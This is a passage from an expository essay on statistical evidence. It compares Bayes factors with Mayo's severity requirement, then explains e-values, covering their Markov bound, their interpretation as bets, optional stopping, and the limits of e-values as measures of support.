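Van Dongen and colleagues show how accurate predictions get larger Bayes factors when they are more precise. In their example, veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder receive psychotherapy with or without a drug. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate below 50% without the drug and above 50% with it, while a specific one puts the rates at 20–30% and 70–80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model that treats all success rates as equally probable. If treatment succeeds for a quarter of the patients without the drug and three-quarters of those with it, the specific hypothesis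 gets a Bayes factor of 4.4 from eight patients, while the vague one gets 3.9 from forty.

They also object that severity ignores what is normal. Suppose the water should be at 100°F, and 153°F is an emergency. An average reading of 152°F clearly calls for action, yet the severity of "above 153°F" is only 0.16. Mayo answers that a reading 52 standard errors above normal would suggest a faulty instrument, and that the data do not support 153°F well just because they fit it better than 100°F, since by that standard they would support 154°F too. This is a good answer about evidence, but whether to act is a separate question that depends on how much harm waiting could do. A temperature just under the danger level may justify action.

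Mayo objects that a Bayes factor can be high for a claim that has barely been tested. Observing a single white swan gives "90% of swans are white" an infinite Bayes factor against "all swans are black", although it does almost nothing to rule out other percentages.

Searching through data causes a related problem. Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers look for a benefit in 20 independent groups of patients. The chance that at least one group gives a p-value below 0.05 is 64%. If the researchers then claim that the drug helps that group, the search reduces how severely the claim has been tested but does not change its Bayes factor. Van Dongen and colleagues accept this, and build severity into the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. Mayo objects that this does not affect how they assess the evidence once they have the data. Giving the claim a low prior would not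 satisfy her either, because she objects to how the claim was found, not to how believable it is.

The reviewer in *Error and Inference* (2011) could not see why a p-value would meet the severity requirement if a Bayes factor would not. Mayo allows other measures of fit, provided the user also works out how often the method would produce such a good fit if the claim were false. Severity is therefore a form of error control applied to a particular claim.

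The severity requirement also limits which claims can pass a test. Mayo treats the eclipse measurements of 1919 as a test of whether the sun bends starlight by more than 0.87 seconds of arc, the Newtonian value. Passing that test severely is evidence for a deflection larger than that, but not for the whole of general relativity.

### E-values

An e-value is the observed value of a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Larger values count as stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. The "e" can stand for "expectation". According to Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, the name dates only from about 2020, though the idea is much older.

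The likelihood ratio of a rival hypothesis to a simple null hypothesis is an e-value. If the null is true, the rival is false, so by Turing's theorem the expected factor in the rival's favour is 1.

The bound on misleading evidence follows from Markov's inequality for every e-value. Let p be the probability that the statistic reaches k or more when the null hypothesis is true. Those cases contribute at least k × p to its expected value, and the other cases contribute zero or more. Since the expected value is at most 1, k × p is at most 1, and p is at most 1/k.

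An e-value also describes the result of a bet. Someone starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that a coin is fair. Their money grows by 20% on each head and shrinks by 20% on each tail, so their expected gain is zero if the coin is fair. After 60 heads and 40 tails they have $7.49, which is also the likelihood ratio for a 0.6 chance of heads against a fair coin. Under the bound, a fair coin will produce at least this much no more than 13% of the time. The actual figure for 100 tosses is 2.8%, so the bound is conservative. *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) points out that it is exact only for a statistic that equals k with probability 1/k and is otherwise zero.

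The ratio for a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds is an e-value if someone names that deck before turning over a card. An ordinary deck then gives a ratio of 52 with probability 1/52 and zero otherwise, so the expected value is 1. If they instead choose the trick deck to match the card they have just seen, the ratio is always 52, and so is its expected value, so it is not an e-value. Requiring an expected value of at most 1 under the ordinary deck therefore excludes the tailor-made rivals that Barnard and Mayo complained about.

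With bets like these on successive tosses, the bound also holds if people check the results as they go. Even if the bettor plans to stop on reaching $20, the chance of ever getting there against a fair coin is at most 5%, because no stopping rule can make a fair bet profitable on average. By contrast, someone who calculates an ordinary p-value after every toss is certain to get one below 0.05 eventually, even if the coin is fair. Ramdas and Wang add that scientists can multiply e-values from successive studies, even if they did the second study because the first looked promising.

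### Choosing the bet

When the null hypothesis is composite, an e-value's expected value must be at most 1 under each member of the hypothesis. For example, a bet against "the new treatment succeeds at most 20% of the time" could multiply the stake by 2.5 for each success and by 0.625 for each failure. The expected multiplier is 1 if the success rate is 20% and 0.81 if it is 10%. In Zhang's example, nine successes in 17 patients give an e-value of 89, with no prior over the rates up to 20%. A Bayes factor that averages over those rates would not generally be an e-value, because its expected value is 1 only on average across them.

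The multipliers 2.5 and 0.625 come from choosing a rival success rate of 50%, and a different rival would give a different e-value. For the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100, betting on a 0.6 chance of heads gives an e-value of 7.5, while betting on 0.75 gives 0.03. *E-values as statistical evidence* describes two ways to handle a composite alternative. One is to average over its members with a prior. The other is to estimate the chance of heads before each toss from the tosses so far, and bet on that estimate.

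Estimating the chance of heads can be equivalent to using a prior. If the bettor estimates it by Carnap's rule with λ = 2, the final e-value is 0.91, exactly the same as from a uniform prior over all chances of heads. The choice of prior or estimate affects how quickly evidence accumulates, but the 1/k bound holds even if the choice is poor. Ramdas and Wang prefer the bet with the highest expected logarithm if the alternative is true. For two simple hypotheses, the resulting e-value is the likelihood ratio, and its expected logarithm is the expected weight of evidence that Turing used to plan his work.

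A small e-value need not support the null hypothesis. Someone who never bets keeps $1 whatever the data, and a reckless bettor can lose money even when the null hypothesis is false. Evans denies that e-values measure evidence, since they do not show when the evidence favours the null hypothesis. Using a likelihood ratio in both directions requires a separate guarantee for each. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) explain in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* that a likelihood ratio is an e-value only relative to a particular distribution. The guarantee for the ratio of 7.5 holds if the coin is fair, and the guarantee for its inverse holds if the chance of heads is 0.6.

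A large e-value need not support any rival hypothesis either. *E-values as statistical evidence* gives the example of compressing a random number generator's output with a program such as zip. A saving of ten bits corresponds to an e-value of 1,024, which is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the bits are random, but nobody would conclude that the generator follows the odd probability distribution implied by the zip format.

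An e-value controls error whatever the rival hypothesis, but it measures support only if the rival is worth considering, as Good's urn shows. Any 5% significance test becomes an e-value if we score 20 when the p-value is at most 0.05 and zero otherwise. With 45,300 black balls in 90,000 draws, this e-value is 20 against the null hypothesis that half the balls are black. The likelihood ratio of "51 are black" to "50 are black" is also an e-value for this null, but it equals only 1/400. Both e-values obey the 1/k bound, but the score of 20 compares the null with an artificial rival that gives all its probability to the most extreme 5% of results, which no urn of this kind would do.
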